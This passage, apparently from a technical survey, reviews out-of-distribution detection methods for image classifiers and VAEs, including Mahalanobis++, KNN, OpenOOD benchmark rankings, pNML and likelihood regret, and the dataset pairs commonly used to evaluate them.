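In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined why the score works well on some networks and badly on others. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, its FPR95 was 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with a less accurate vision transformer (ViT). They traced the failure to the length of the feature vectors. A Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions produces vectors of nearly constant length, but the lengths in SwinV2-B varied widely between and within classes. Short vectors received low scores whether the image was ID or OOD. Artificially lengthening the feature vectors of OOD images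 improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

One possible explanation is that Gaussian draws concentrate on a shell away from the mean. Under the fitted model, a typical ID image scores about 1,024, one unit for each feature. An image with features close to zero lacks most of that variation, so it can be closer to a class mean than real members of the class are. Plain black or single-colour images produce weak activations and short feature vectors, and the score often accepts them.

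Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. This lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. They also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images, counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. With the original score, SwinV2-B failed 10 of these tests and a ViT pretrained on image captions failed 14. Neither model failed any with the normalised score.

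Relative Mahalanobis, a 2021 variant, also fits one Gaussian to the features of all classes together and subtracts the distance under it. This should largely cancel whatever all the training photographs share, as the background model does for likelihoods, and is meant to help with near-OOD data.

### Distance to the nearest training features

The k-nearest-neighbours (KNN) score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It is the distance from the new input's feature vector to the $k$-th closest training vector, after all vectors are scaled to length 1. Calculating this distance does not require the training labels.

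If $k$ is 1, a single stray training image can make similar foreign images look familiar. For example, one aeroplane among the bird photographs would lower the score of every aeroplane like it. A larger $k$ avoids this, but if $k$ exceeds the number of images in a rare class, the $k$-th neighbour always belongs to another class, and ordinary members of the rare class get high scores.

KNN needs much more storage than Mahalanobis. With 1.2 million training images and 1,024 features, the stored vectors take about 4.9 gigabytes, and each new input requires a search through them. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) list KNN among the methods that can increase the time per input by orders of magnitude. They also warn that an attacker may be able to recover private information from stored features.

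KNN weights all directions in feature space equally, while the Mahalanobis score gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. Both scores fail when the network maps out-of-distribution images close to in-distribution ones.

### Rankings on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a shared benchmark and code library that runs many detectors on the same classifiers and datasets. The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, another trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000. They chose each method's settings using OOD validation images that share no classes with the OOD test images. ASH removes or rescales some of the network's internal activations before computing the energy.

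| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.829 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.917 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
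| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

None of the eight scores is the best on every benchmark. KNN is the best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet. ASH is the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. MSP, the oldest and simplest, is the best on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200.

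Using logits instead of probabilities helps mainly on far-OOD data for the full ImageNet, where it raises the AUROC by about 0.04. On near-OOD data, MSP, maximum logit and energy differ by less than 0.01. On CIFAR-10, their near-OOD differences are about as large as the variation between three training runs of the same network. ODIN does worse than MSP on all three near-OOD tests now that it is tuned on OOD images unlike those in the test.

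For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets show digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how well detectors did on them, so it is unsurprising that all the scores do better on the far-OOD group.

In these tests, only new classes count as OOD, and the ID data are ordinary photographs. Zhang and colleagues also added damaged, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID data. MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet then fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and the AUROC of most other scores fell by more than 0.10. The scores therefore respond to covariate shift as well as to new classes.

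### Rankings on other networks

Müller and Hein computed FPR95 for 44 public ImageNet classifiers, averaged over the five OOD datasets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet. Some of these datasets contain images of ImageNet classes, which makes a very low FPR95 hard to reach. The table shows six of the classifiers and the average over all 44. "21k" means pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis score computed on normalised features.

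| Classifier | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | KNN | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 75.8% | 95.9% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0% | 48.4% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4% | 70.2% | 90.9% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| SwinV2-B, 21k | 43.4% | 35.3% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16, 21k | 46.5% | 34.6% | 33.7% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
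| EVA02-L/14, 21k | 27.0% | 24.3% | 22.6% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| Average of 44 | 52.7% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

In the first row, Mahalanobis is the best score for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, whereas in OpenOOD it was by far the worst. The architecture and OOD datasets are the same, but OpenOOD's network classifies 76.2% of test images correctly and Müller and Hein's 80.9%, so the two were trained differently. Mahalanobis performs poorly again after contrastive training, which teaches a network to give images of the same class similar features. It then accepts 95.5% of the OOD images, and normalising the features lowers this to 44.5%.

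Energy has about the same average as MSP, but its results vary much more. It accepts nearly all OOD images with the ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, but does much better than MSP on the three pretrained transformers. We would expect this variation if training leaves the overall level of the logits largely unconstrained. A version of ASH, the leader on ImageNet in OpenOOD, had an average FPR95 of 90.7% over the 44 classifiers.

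Mahalanobis++ comes closest to being the best score across classifiers. It was the best of 16 scores for 30 of the 44 classifiers, and its average of 34.9% was about 7 points lower than that of relative Mahalanobis, the strongest competitor without normalised features. Normalisation did not help on three classifiers, two of which were ViTs whose feature vectors already had nearly constant length.

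Müller and Hein proposed Mahalanobis++ and ran the comparison themselves, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give the method some independent support. In their ImageNet tests, Mahalanobis++ ranked first in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score, while the original Mahalanobis score ranked first in 6%. On smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis++ usually beat the original but was rarely among the best scores.

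For those smaller datasets, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on a pretrained ViT that they trained further on each dataset. They grouped OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their CLIP similarity to the training data. They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted inputs as the threshold loosens, so their figures are not comparable with AUROCs. They used only correctly classified ID images, to avoid rewarding a score for flagging misclassified ones.

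On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were most often among the leading scores for near-OOD data, but scores based on feature geometry became the leaders as the data grew less similar to the training data. On the ViT, the leading scores for middle and far-OOD data were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing an input's features from a few main directions in feature space. A designer who tested only on far-OOD data, or on only one kind of network, could easily pick the wrong score for another case.

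### The effect of training

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the study of 56 ResNet-50 training recipes mentioned earlier, isolates the effect of training. It keeps the architecture and the ImageNet training images fixed and changes only how the network learns from them. It tests 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, in four groups ranging from near-OOD photographs to digits and synthetic images.

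The group of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular combination of training recipe and detector for 21%, more than either the recipe or the detector alone. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore weak evidence of their ranking on another, even if the two networks have the same architecture. Strong regularisation such as MixUp squeezed the features together and narrowed the range of maximum logits, which increased the overlap between ID and OOD scores.

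SCALE, which also rescales internal activations, had the best mean rank, but it was only 5.15 out of 21. Many of the leading methods, including SCALE and ASH, performed at or near their best with the original ResNet-50 training recipe, which researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. For networks trained with more modern recipes, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, whose results varied less.

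In the same study, MSP confused difficult ID images with OOD ones more than KNN did. Its AUROC for separating ID from OOD images was 0.907 when the network had classified the ID images correctly, but 0.677 when it had misclassified them. For KNN, the figures were 0.891 and 0.840. On the separate task of telling correct from incorrect predictions, MSP reached 0.848 and KNN 0.632. KNN is therefore the better choice for a system that needs to detect OOD inputs, and MSP for one that mainly needs to catch the classifier's errors.

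No score is best in every setting, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict a shortlist of scores that would suit a given network. They described each network by eight measurements of its features on the training data, such as how tightly each class clusters, and used VGG-13 networks to learn which scores suit which measurements. For ResNet-18 networks, the best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best available score than any fixed choice did. But for ImageNet classifiers and ViTs, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so the method has so far worked only between closely related networks.

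### The "wrong questions" objection

Li and colleagues argue that a better score cannot fix these methods, because training requires a classifier to learn only what separates its known classes from one another, not what separates them from everything else. In their view, high label uncertainty or an unusual position in feature space therefore does not establish whether an input came from the training source.

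One test of feature-based detection used a ResNet-18 trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, with dogs as OOD data. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped heavily.

Li and colleagues then tried to measure how much information the features contain. They trained a linear classifier on the features to tell ImageNet photographs from OOD images, which a real detector could not do because it has no OOD examples. On ImageNet-OOD, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect even with features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet. They call this shortfall irreducible for any score based on the features.

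That conclusion is too strong. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, which would work poorly if OOD features surrounded a class. The distance to the class mean could still separate them perfectly. The experiment does show that the separation is not simple, even when the classifier is trained with the correct labels.

In another experiment, they reduced the features to a few main directions and used the OOD data to decide how many to keep. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis by more than 0.10 on average, so the features often contained useful information that the ordinary score did not use. But the directions that were best for one OOD dataset could make detection worse on others. A designer therefore cannot know which features to trust without deciding what kind of OOD data to expect, as with density models.

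Scores based on the outputs also do poorly on some ID and OOD images. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have several correct labels. These photographs are ID by definition, but the output scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also did no better than chance at detecting images of striped textures, because the classifiers' confidence was as high on these images as on ordinary photographs.

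Li and colleagues also report a failure on text, though whether it is a failure depends on what counts as OOD. They used a language model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. At the FPR95 threshold, over 95% of sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, were classed as in-distribution based on their uncertainty scores. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model's confidence may often have been justified, as with the weblogs in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests.

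The reply to this objection is that a score can measure one thing and still be a useful sign of another. With a pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis++ accepted only 1.3% of iNaturalist's plant images, although nobody had trained the network to recognise foreign images. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and that pretraining on many classes generally helps because a network with more varied features is less likely to confuse new objects with familiar ones. Label uncertainty is also worth knowing when the purpose is to avoid wrong answers, whether or not the input is foreign.

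The objection therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless. How well they work depends on how closely the out-of-distribution images resemble the known classes. With the same ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis++ wrongly accepted 46.9% of the images in SSB-hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's. A designer could infer little about such cases from a good result on images that look very different from the known classes.

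A more direct remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tested this on a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class.

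## Scoring an input by how far the model would have to change

The classifier scores described so far leave the trained network unchanged. Another approach, which comes from coding theory, scores an input by its regret, or how much better the model predicts it after being refitted. If the input resembles the training data, the model already fits it about as well as it can, so refitting helps little.

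### The cost of choosing a model after seeing the data

Suppose we want a short code for the results of two coin tosses, and our model can be any coin, fair or biased. If we choose the coin after seeing the tosses, two heads take 0 bits, because a coin that always lands heads gives them a probability of 1. Two tails also take 0 bits. For one head and one tail, in either order, the best coin is fair, and the code takes 2 bits. No real code has these lengths, because whoever decodes the message doesn't know which coin we chose. The lengths imply probabilities of 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 2.5, but Kraft's inequality limits the sum to 1.

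Normalised maximum likelihood (NML), which *Deep pNML* traces to work by Shtarkov in 1987, divides each of these probabilities by their total. For data $y$ and a family of models $p_\theta$,

$$q_{\text{NML}}(y) = \frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(y)}{C}, \qquad C = \sum_{y'} \max_\theta p_\theta(y').$$

The four results now have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The corresponding code length is the stochastic complexity of the data, a term due to Jorma Rissanen:

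$$-\log_2 q_{\text{NML}}(y) = -\log_2 \max_\theta p_\theta(y) + \log_2 C.$$

The stochastic complexity is 1.32 bits for two heads and 3.32 bits for a head followed by a tail. Each is 1.32 bits longer than the code based on the best coin for that result, and this excess is the regret. No code has a smaller worst-case regret, because any other distribution has to give at least one result a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that result is higher.

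The term $\log_2 C$ measures how flexible the family is. If the family contains only the fair coin, $C$ is 1 and the term is zero. If the family could fit each of the four results perfectly, $C$ would be 4 and every result would take 2 bits, the same as writing it down directly. Stochastic complexity therefore depends on the family of models, unlike compressed length, which depends on a general-purpose program.

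### Trying every label

For a classifier, the training set is fixed and the only unknown is the label of the test input. Predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML) applies the same idea to that label. For an input $x$ with $K$ possible labels, it works as follows:

1. Add $x$ to the training set with the first label and refit the classifier.
2. Record $\hat p_1$, the probability that the refitted classifier gives this label for $x$.
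3. Go back to the original classifier and repeat for each of the other labels.
4. Add up the recorded probabilities to get $C = \sum_i \hat p_i$. The regret is $\Gamma = \log C$, and $\hat p_i / C$ is the new prediction for label $i$.

The recorded probabilities can add up to more than 1 because each comes from a different refit. In an invented example, a classifier of cats and dogs is refitted with a familiar photograph of a cat. It might give "cat" a probability of 0.99 after refitting with that label, but give "dog" only 0.05 after refitting with "dog", because one wrong label can't outweigh thousands of correctly labelled cats. The sum is 1.04, so the regret is $\ln 1.04$, or about 0.04. For a photograph of an aeroplane, the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.90, because nothing in the training data contradicts either label. The regret is then $\ln 1.85$, or about 0.62.

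Fogel and Feder proved in 2018 that pNML has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Regret here is a predictor's log-loss minus that of a classifier refitted using the correct label, which is unknown at test time. pNML's regret is exactly $\log C$, whichever label is correct.

*Deep pNML* applies the procedure to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, updating only the last block and the output layer. Each of the ten labels requires ten more passes through the training set. Scoring one image therefore takes 100 passes, compared with 200 for the original training, so the method is impractical for most uses.

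The original network classified 91.83% of the test images correctly. Refitting with each test image's correct label raised this to 98.75%, so one added example was enough to reverse most of the errors. The regret tended to be higher for images that the original network got wrong. About 70% of the test images had a regret below 0.23 (in base-10 logarithms, where the maximum for ten classes is 1), and pNML classified 99% of those correctly. Like MSP, the regret therefore responds to difficult ID inputs as well as to OOD ones.

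An input's regret also depends on the quality of the training set. When a fifth of the training images had random labels, the average regret on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

*Deep pNML* uses SVHN and random noise as OOD data and measures detection by the divergence between the histograms of ID and OOD scores. For noise, the divergence was 3.58 for the regret and 0.79 for MSP. This difference is large, but we can't compare the divergence with an AUROC because it measures how much the two histograms differ, not how many inputs would be misclassified at a given threshold.

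### A formula for the last layer

*Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Koby Bibas, Meir Feder and Tal Hassner, avoids the heavy computation of refitting by keeping the network's features fixed and updating only the last layer, using an exact formula for least squares. Classifiers are normally trained with a different loss, so the formula only approximates the result of actual refitting.

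If the classifier gives a label the probability $p$, refitting with that label raises its logit by $a \times (-\ln p)$ and leaves the other logits alone. The number $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the features. The label's new probability is $p/(p + p^a(1-p))$, so the regret over $K$ classes is

$$\Gamma = \ln \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_i^{\,a}\,(1-p_i)}.$$

To find $a$, let $\phi$ be the feature vector of the test input, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training inputs. Then

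$$a = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \phi^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi.$$

This makes $a$ small when $\phi$ points in a direction that is common among the training features and large when the direction is rare. Suppose $\phi$ has length 1 and lies along a principal direction of the training features. If the squared components of the training features along that direction sum to 99, $a$ is 0.01. If they sum to 1, the same as the test input's own squared component, $a$ is 0.5. If they sum to 0, $a$ is 1.

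For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $a = 0.5$, the two terms of the sum are 0.905 and 0.260. They add up to 1.165, which gives a regret of 0.152. The table shows the regret for other values.

| Class probabilities | $a = 0$ | $a = 0.1$ | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.159 | 0.292 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.152 | 0.361 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.405 |

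A confident classifier can therefore hide a foreign input. An input with very unusual features ($a = 0.5$) and a confidence of 0.999 has a regret of 0.029. A much more ordinary input ($a = 0.1$) whose label is nearly a toss-up has a regret of 0.034, so the detector would flag it first. For small $a$, the regret is approximately

$$\Gamma \approx a \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,(1-p_i)\,(-\ln p_i),$$

which is the unusualness of the features multiplied by a measure of label uncertainty. Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 divides this second factor by 31.

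Two things limit the problem. One is the number of classes, because every unlikely label adds its own term to the sum. If a classifier with 100 classes has a confidence of 0.999 and the other 99 classes share the rest equally, the regret at $a = 0.5$ is 0.272 instead of 0.029. The other is that confidence no longer lowers the regret when $a$ reaches 1. Bibas, Feder and Hassner state that an input far from the decision boundary has zero regret in any direction, but by their own formula this holds only for $a$ below 1. At $a = 1$, each term becomes $1/(2-p_i)$, and the most confident prediction in the table has the highest regret. (They print $2 - p_i^2$ here, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

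The formula does improve on MSP for inputs that are familiar but ambiguous. Bibas, Feder and Hassner illustrate this with two features and two classes from a set of iris flower measurements. The classes overlap so much that the classifier's confidence stays below 0.7 everywhere. The regret is low around the training data, even where the two classes mix, and high where there are no training data. MSP would mark the mixed area as likely out-of-distribution.

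Before computing the regret, they scale all feature vectors to length 1, because they found that OOD inputs tend to have shorter ones. Halving the length of $\phi$ divides $r$ by four, so without scaling, short vectors would make OOD inputs look familiar. Müller and Hein later found the same problem in the Mahalanobis score and fixed it the same way.

The method needs no OOD data, settings or training labels beyond those used to train the classifier. For 512 features, it stores a matrix of 262,144 numbers, about 1 megabyte, and scoring a new input takes one multiplication by that matrix. The k-nearest-neighbours score needs far more memory and computation.

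### Results for classifiers

Bibas, Feder and Hassner compared the regret with MSP on the same trained DenseNet and ResNet-34. The regret had the higher AUROC for both networks on all 25 pairs of datasets. The table shows some of the results.

| ID | OOD | DenseNet, MSP | DenseNet, regret | ResNet-34, MSP | ResNet-34, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.899 | 0.984 | 0.899 | 0.951 |
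| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes, resized | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.911 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.826 | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes, resized | 0.708 | 0.966 | 0.756 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.306 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 0.865 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.974 |

The noise results are a good test of whether the regret can detect out-of-distribution inputs when the model is confident about them. The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 was usually more confident on noise than on real photographs, which is why MSP had an AUROC of only 0.306. The regret still separated noise from photographs perfectly, so the features of noise must have been unusual enough to outweigh the model's confidence.

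The regret's advantage over other baselines depends on the network. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the regret beat ODIN on all eight OOD sets. With the ResNet-34, ODIN was ahead on five of the eight, although it was tuned on OOD data. Gram, a method that compares feature correlations at many layers, also beat the regret on most of these sets, reaching 0.973 on SVHN with the DenseNet and 0.960 with the ResNet-34.

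On a WideResNet already trained for energy-based detection, the regret's largest gain over the energy score was for CIFAR-100 against a resized version of Tiny ImageNet, where AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.870. On SVHN, the regret gave no gain (0.964, against 0.965 for energy). For Gaussian noise, AUROC rose from 0.920 to 0.998 and FPR95 fell from 90.4% to zero.

The main comparisons leave out CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the standard near-OOD pair. Both datasets did serve as OOD inputs for a classifier of 30 ImageNet classes, and a ResNet-101's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.912 to 0.995. But those small images were enlarged to 254 × 254 pixels, which can make detection trivial.

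Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier give independent evidence on near-OOD data in their 2025 comparison. For each setting, they report a leading group of scores that are statistically indistinguishable from the best. For pretrained ViTs trained further on CIFAR-10, the regret was in the leading group on near-OOD data (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), along with a score based on reconstruction error. The regret was also in the leading group on far-OOD data (scenes and textures). On the datasets between near and far, a different reconstruction score was the only one in the leading group.

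With VGG-13 networks trained from scratch, the paper does not name the regret among the leading scores. For these networks, keeping only the main directions of the predicted class's features before computing the class probabilities improved the regret in 40 of 48 comparisons and placed it in two more leading groups. Keeping the main directions of all classes together made it worse in 38 of 40 comparisons.

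This pattern is consistent with the formula. On the pretrained ViTs, the other leading scores, like $a$, measured how far an input lay outside the directions common in training. The regret therefore seems best suited to networks on which such scores already work, and the fact that it beat MSP in every comparison is partly due to the datasets and networks tested.

### Refitting a variational autoencoder

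The same idea applies to density models. For a family of models with NML constant $C$, the trained model's code length minus the input's stochastic complexity is

$$-\log p(x) - \big[-\log \max_\theta p_\theta(x) + \log C\big] = \log\frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p(x)} - \log C.$$

Since $C$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by how much refitting raises their likelihood gives the same order as ranking them by a complexity-corrected score that uses stochastic complexity instead of compressed length.

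A large generative model can fit almost any single image if all of its weights are free to change, so the gain says little about whether the image is foreign. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, solve this by refitting only part of a variational autoencoder. In a VAE, an encoder turns an image $x$ into a distribution $q_\phi(z \mid x)$ over short latent codes, and a decoder turns a code $z$ back into pixel probabilities. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

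$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\theta$ for the decoder's. The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the image from its code, and the second is a penalty for codes that differ from the assumed distribution $p(z)$. To score an image, Xiao and colleagues take these steps:

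1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained VAE.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder's weights by gradient steps to raise the bound for this image alone.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoder.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second. The difference is the likelihood regret.

The likelihood depends only on the decoder and $p(z)$, so a better encoder doesn't change it but brings the estimate closer to it. The score therefore measures how poorly the trained encoder encodes this image, given what the decoder can do. This is useful because the decoder often reproduces out-of-distribution images well, so reconstruction error alone doesn't reliably identify them.

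The table compares the AUROCs of likelihood regret and three other scores computed for VAEs. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| ID | OOD | Likelihood | PNG correction | Background-model ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
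| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform colours | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.994 |

Likelihood regret is the only score here that never falls to 0.5 or close to it. The PNG correction does slightly better on SVHN, and likelihood regret gives weak results on faces and scenes. Xiao and colleagues attribute the weak results to those images having textures similar to those of CIFAR-10 photographs.

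The background-model ratio worked well on SVHN with PixelCNN++ but fails with a VAE, because the VAE's short code smooths out the pixel detail the ratio depends on.

The PNG correction's failure on noise is less convincing. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to the VAE's average code length for noise, 5.98 bits per dimension, which is only 1.86 more than for CIFAR-10 photographs. The PNG lengths of noise and photographs differ by more than that, so the correction reverses their order. But they describe the noise as uniform over 256 levels. If the pixel values are independent, each has an entropy of 8 bits, and no model's average code can be shorter than that. Either the noise was less random than described or the estimate is wrong. An average of 8 bits or more might have removed the failure.

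#### Which part to refit

Whether the method works depends on which part of the model is refitted. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder as well as the encoder, the AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.124 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.875 to 0.195 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to the results for likelihood alone. A likely reason is that the refitted VAE predicts any simple image almost perfectly, so the second likelihood estimate is about the same for all of them. The difference between the two estimates then ranks images just as the negative log-likelihood does, including the reversal.

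They also tried adjusting the latent code's mean and variance directly, without changing the encoder's weights. This worked slightly less well, with AUROCs of 0.967 on MNIST and 0.843 on SVHN. They suggest that adjusting the weights limits how far the code of a familiar image can move.

Other settings mattered less. The AUROC on SVHN stayed between 0.835 and 0.873 when the weight on the penalty term in training varied from 0.1 to 10. Larger VAEs did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 because they overfitted the training images, which raises the regret of unseen ID images too.

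#### The cost of scoring an image

Xiao and colleagues report that the computation takes under 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one likelihood estimate. The score needs two likelihood estimates, so this figure presumably covers only the refitting, and the total would be about 0.9 seconds. At that speed, scoring 10,000 images one at a time would take about two and a half hours. This is slower than a PNG correction, but the method requires only one trained model and no OOD data. Xiao and colleagues also suggest extending it to other generative models, which would first require finding a part of the model that is safe to refit.

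### The density of linear regions

A network's complexity near an input can also be measured by the local density of linear regions, which is the number of linear regions into which a ReLU network divides a small neighbourhood of the input. Crossing from one region to the next switches at least one unit on or off. Computing this density requires no refitting. It measures how often the network's output changes slope near the input, which is a different quantity from the regret.

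It isn't obvious whether a high or a low density should indicate an OOD input. Hein and colleagues' proof implies that, far enough from the data in almost any direction, a neighbourhood of fixed size lies inside a single region. The density there is low, so a rule that flags high densities would accept these inputs even though they are clearly unlike the training data. A rule that flags low densities would catch them, but it would also flag familiar inputs wherever the network is smooth around its training data.

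## The usual dataset pairs and how they can mislead

Almost every AUROC quoted so far comes from the same experimental design. Researchers train a model on the training split of one public dataset, mix that dataset's test split with the test split of another, and check whether the score ranks images from the second dataset higher. This design is easy to run, but two datasets differ in many ways at once. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in subject, sharpness, contrast and detail, and readers can't tell from the AUROC which of these differences affected the score.

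### The common pairs

| ID | OOD | What differs | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Objects; the digits are simpler images | Whether a score catches foreign images that are easy to predict |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Objects and style; the house numbers are simpler | The same, for colour photographs |
| CelebA | SVHN | Objects and style; the house numbers are simpler | The same, with ID images that all show one kind of thing |
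| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Objects and style; the photographs are more complex | Whether a correction for simple images does harm |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mostly the objects | Whether a score detects new classes in a familiar style |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-colour images, random noise | Everything | The two extremes of complexity |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Image quality | Sensitivity to covariate shift |

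Any usable detector should catch both single-colour images and noise, but likelihood catches only the noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) added a subtler synthetic test, in which the OOD images are photographic negatives of CIFAR-10 images. A negative is as smooth as the original, so complexity scores don't separate the two. The paper's detector, DiffPath, measures the path along which a diffusion model turns an image into noise. A version using only the path's curvature had an AUROC of 0.500, because an image and its negative follow mirror-image paths. A version using six statistics, some of which keep the sign, had an AUROC of 0.994.

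The current convention is to test classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes on two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets, as *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) does. Many tests also use SUN and Places.

| OOD set for ImageNet | Contents | Group |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21k | Near |
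| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes | Near |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species | Far |
| Textures | 5,640 images of 47 kinds of pattern | Far |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 varied photographs | Far |
| SUN | Photographs of scenes | – |
| Places | 9,822 photographs of 50 kinds of scene | – |

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) gives CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 as an example of near-OOD data, because the photographs are similar in style and differ only in content. Its far-OOD example is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where both style and content differ. Among ImageNet classes, a wolf is near-OOD for a classifier trained on dogs.

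A single detector can perform much better on far out-of-distribution datasets than on near ones. Dai and colleagues found that the energy score, used with a classifier built on DINOv2, had an AUROC of 0.955 on iNaturalist (far) and 0.636 on SSB-hard (near).

A "far" pair can still be hard for some scores. Likelihood does worst on pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where it is usually higher for the out-of-distribution images. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, likelihood and most of its successors perform close to chance. Of the 15 detectors based on generative models that Heng and colleagues list for this pair, 13 have AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.62.

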